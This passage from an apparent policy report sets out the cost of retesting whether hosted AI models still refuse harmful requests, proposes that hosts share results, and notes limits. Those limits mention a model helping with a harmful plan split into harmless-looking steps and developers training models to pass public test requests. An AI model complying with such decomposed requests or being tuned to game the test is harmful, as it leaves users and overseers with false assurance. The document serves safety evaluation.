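| 400 long sessions | $368 |
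| A person checks 200 replies, at one minute each | $400 |
| **Each retest** | **$876** |
| One day to set up the test, first time only | $960 |

Testing 60 configurations this way would cost about $53,000, compared with $1.2 million for full evaluations. A small host that rents one H100 chip at $3.85 an hour pays about $34,000 a year. One retest a year would add less than 3% to that bill, but monthly retests would add 31%.

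Hosts could avoid most of this expense by sharing results. If the developer or a public body published a test of a particular model file, serving program and cache format, a host using the same combination could check its installation by sending 100 harmful requests. This would cost a few dollars and, if 3% of refusals had been lost, would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one lost refusal. Results from the long-run test are harder to share because they also depend on the harness and the summary prompt, so application builders would often have to run that test themselves.

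A model could pass this test and still be unsafe. It might help with a harmful plan spread over dozens of harmless-looking steps. Once the test requests became public, developers might also train models to pass them. A public body could make this harder by keeping some requests secret and sending them to commercial hosts through ordinary customer accounts.
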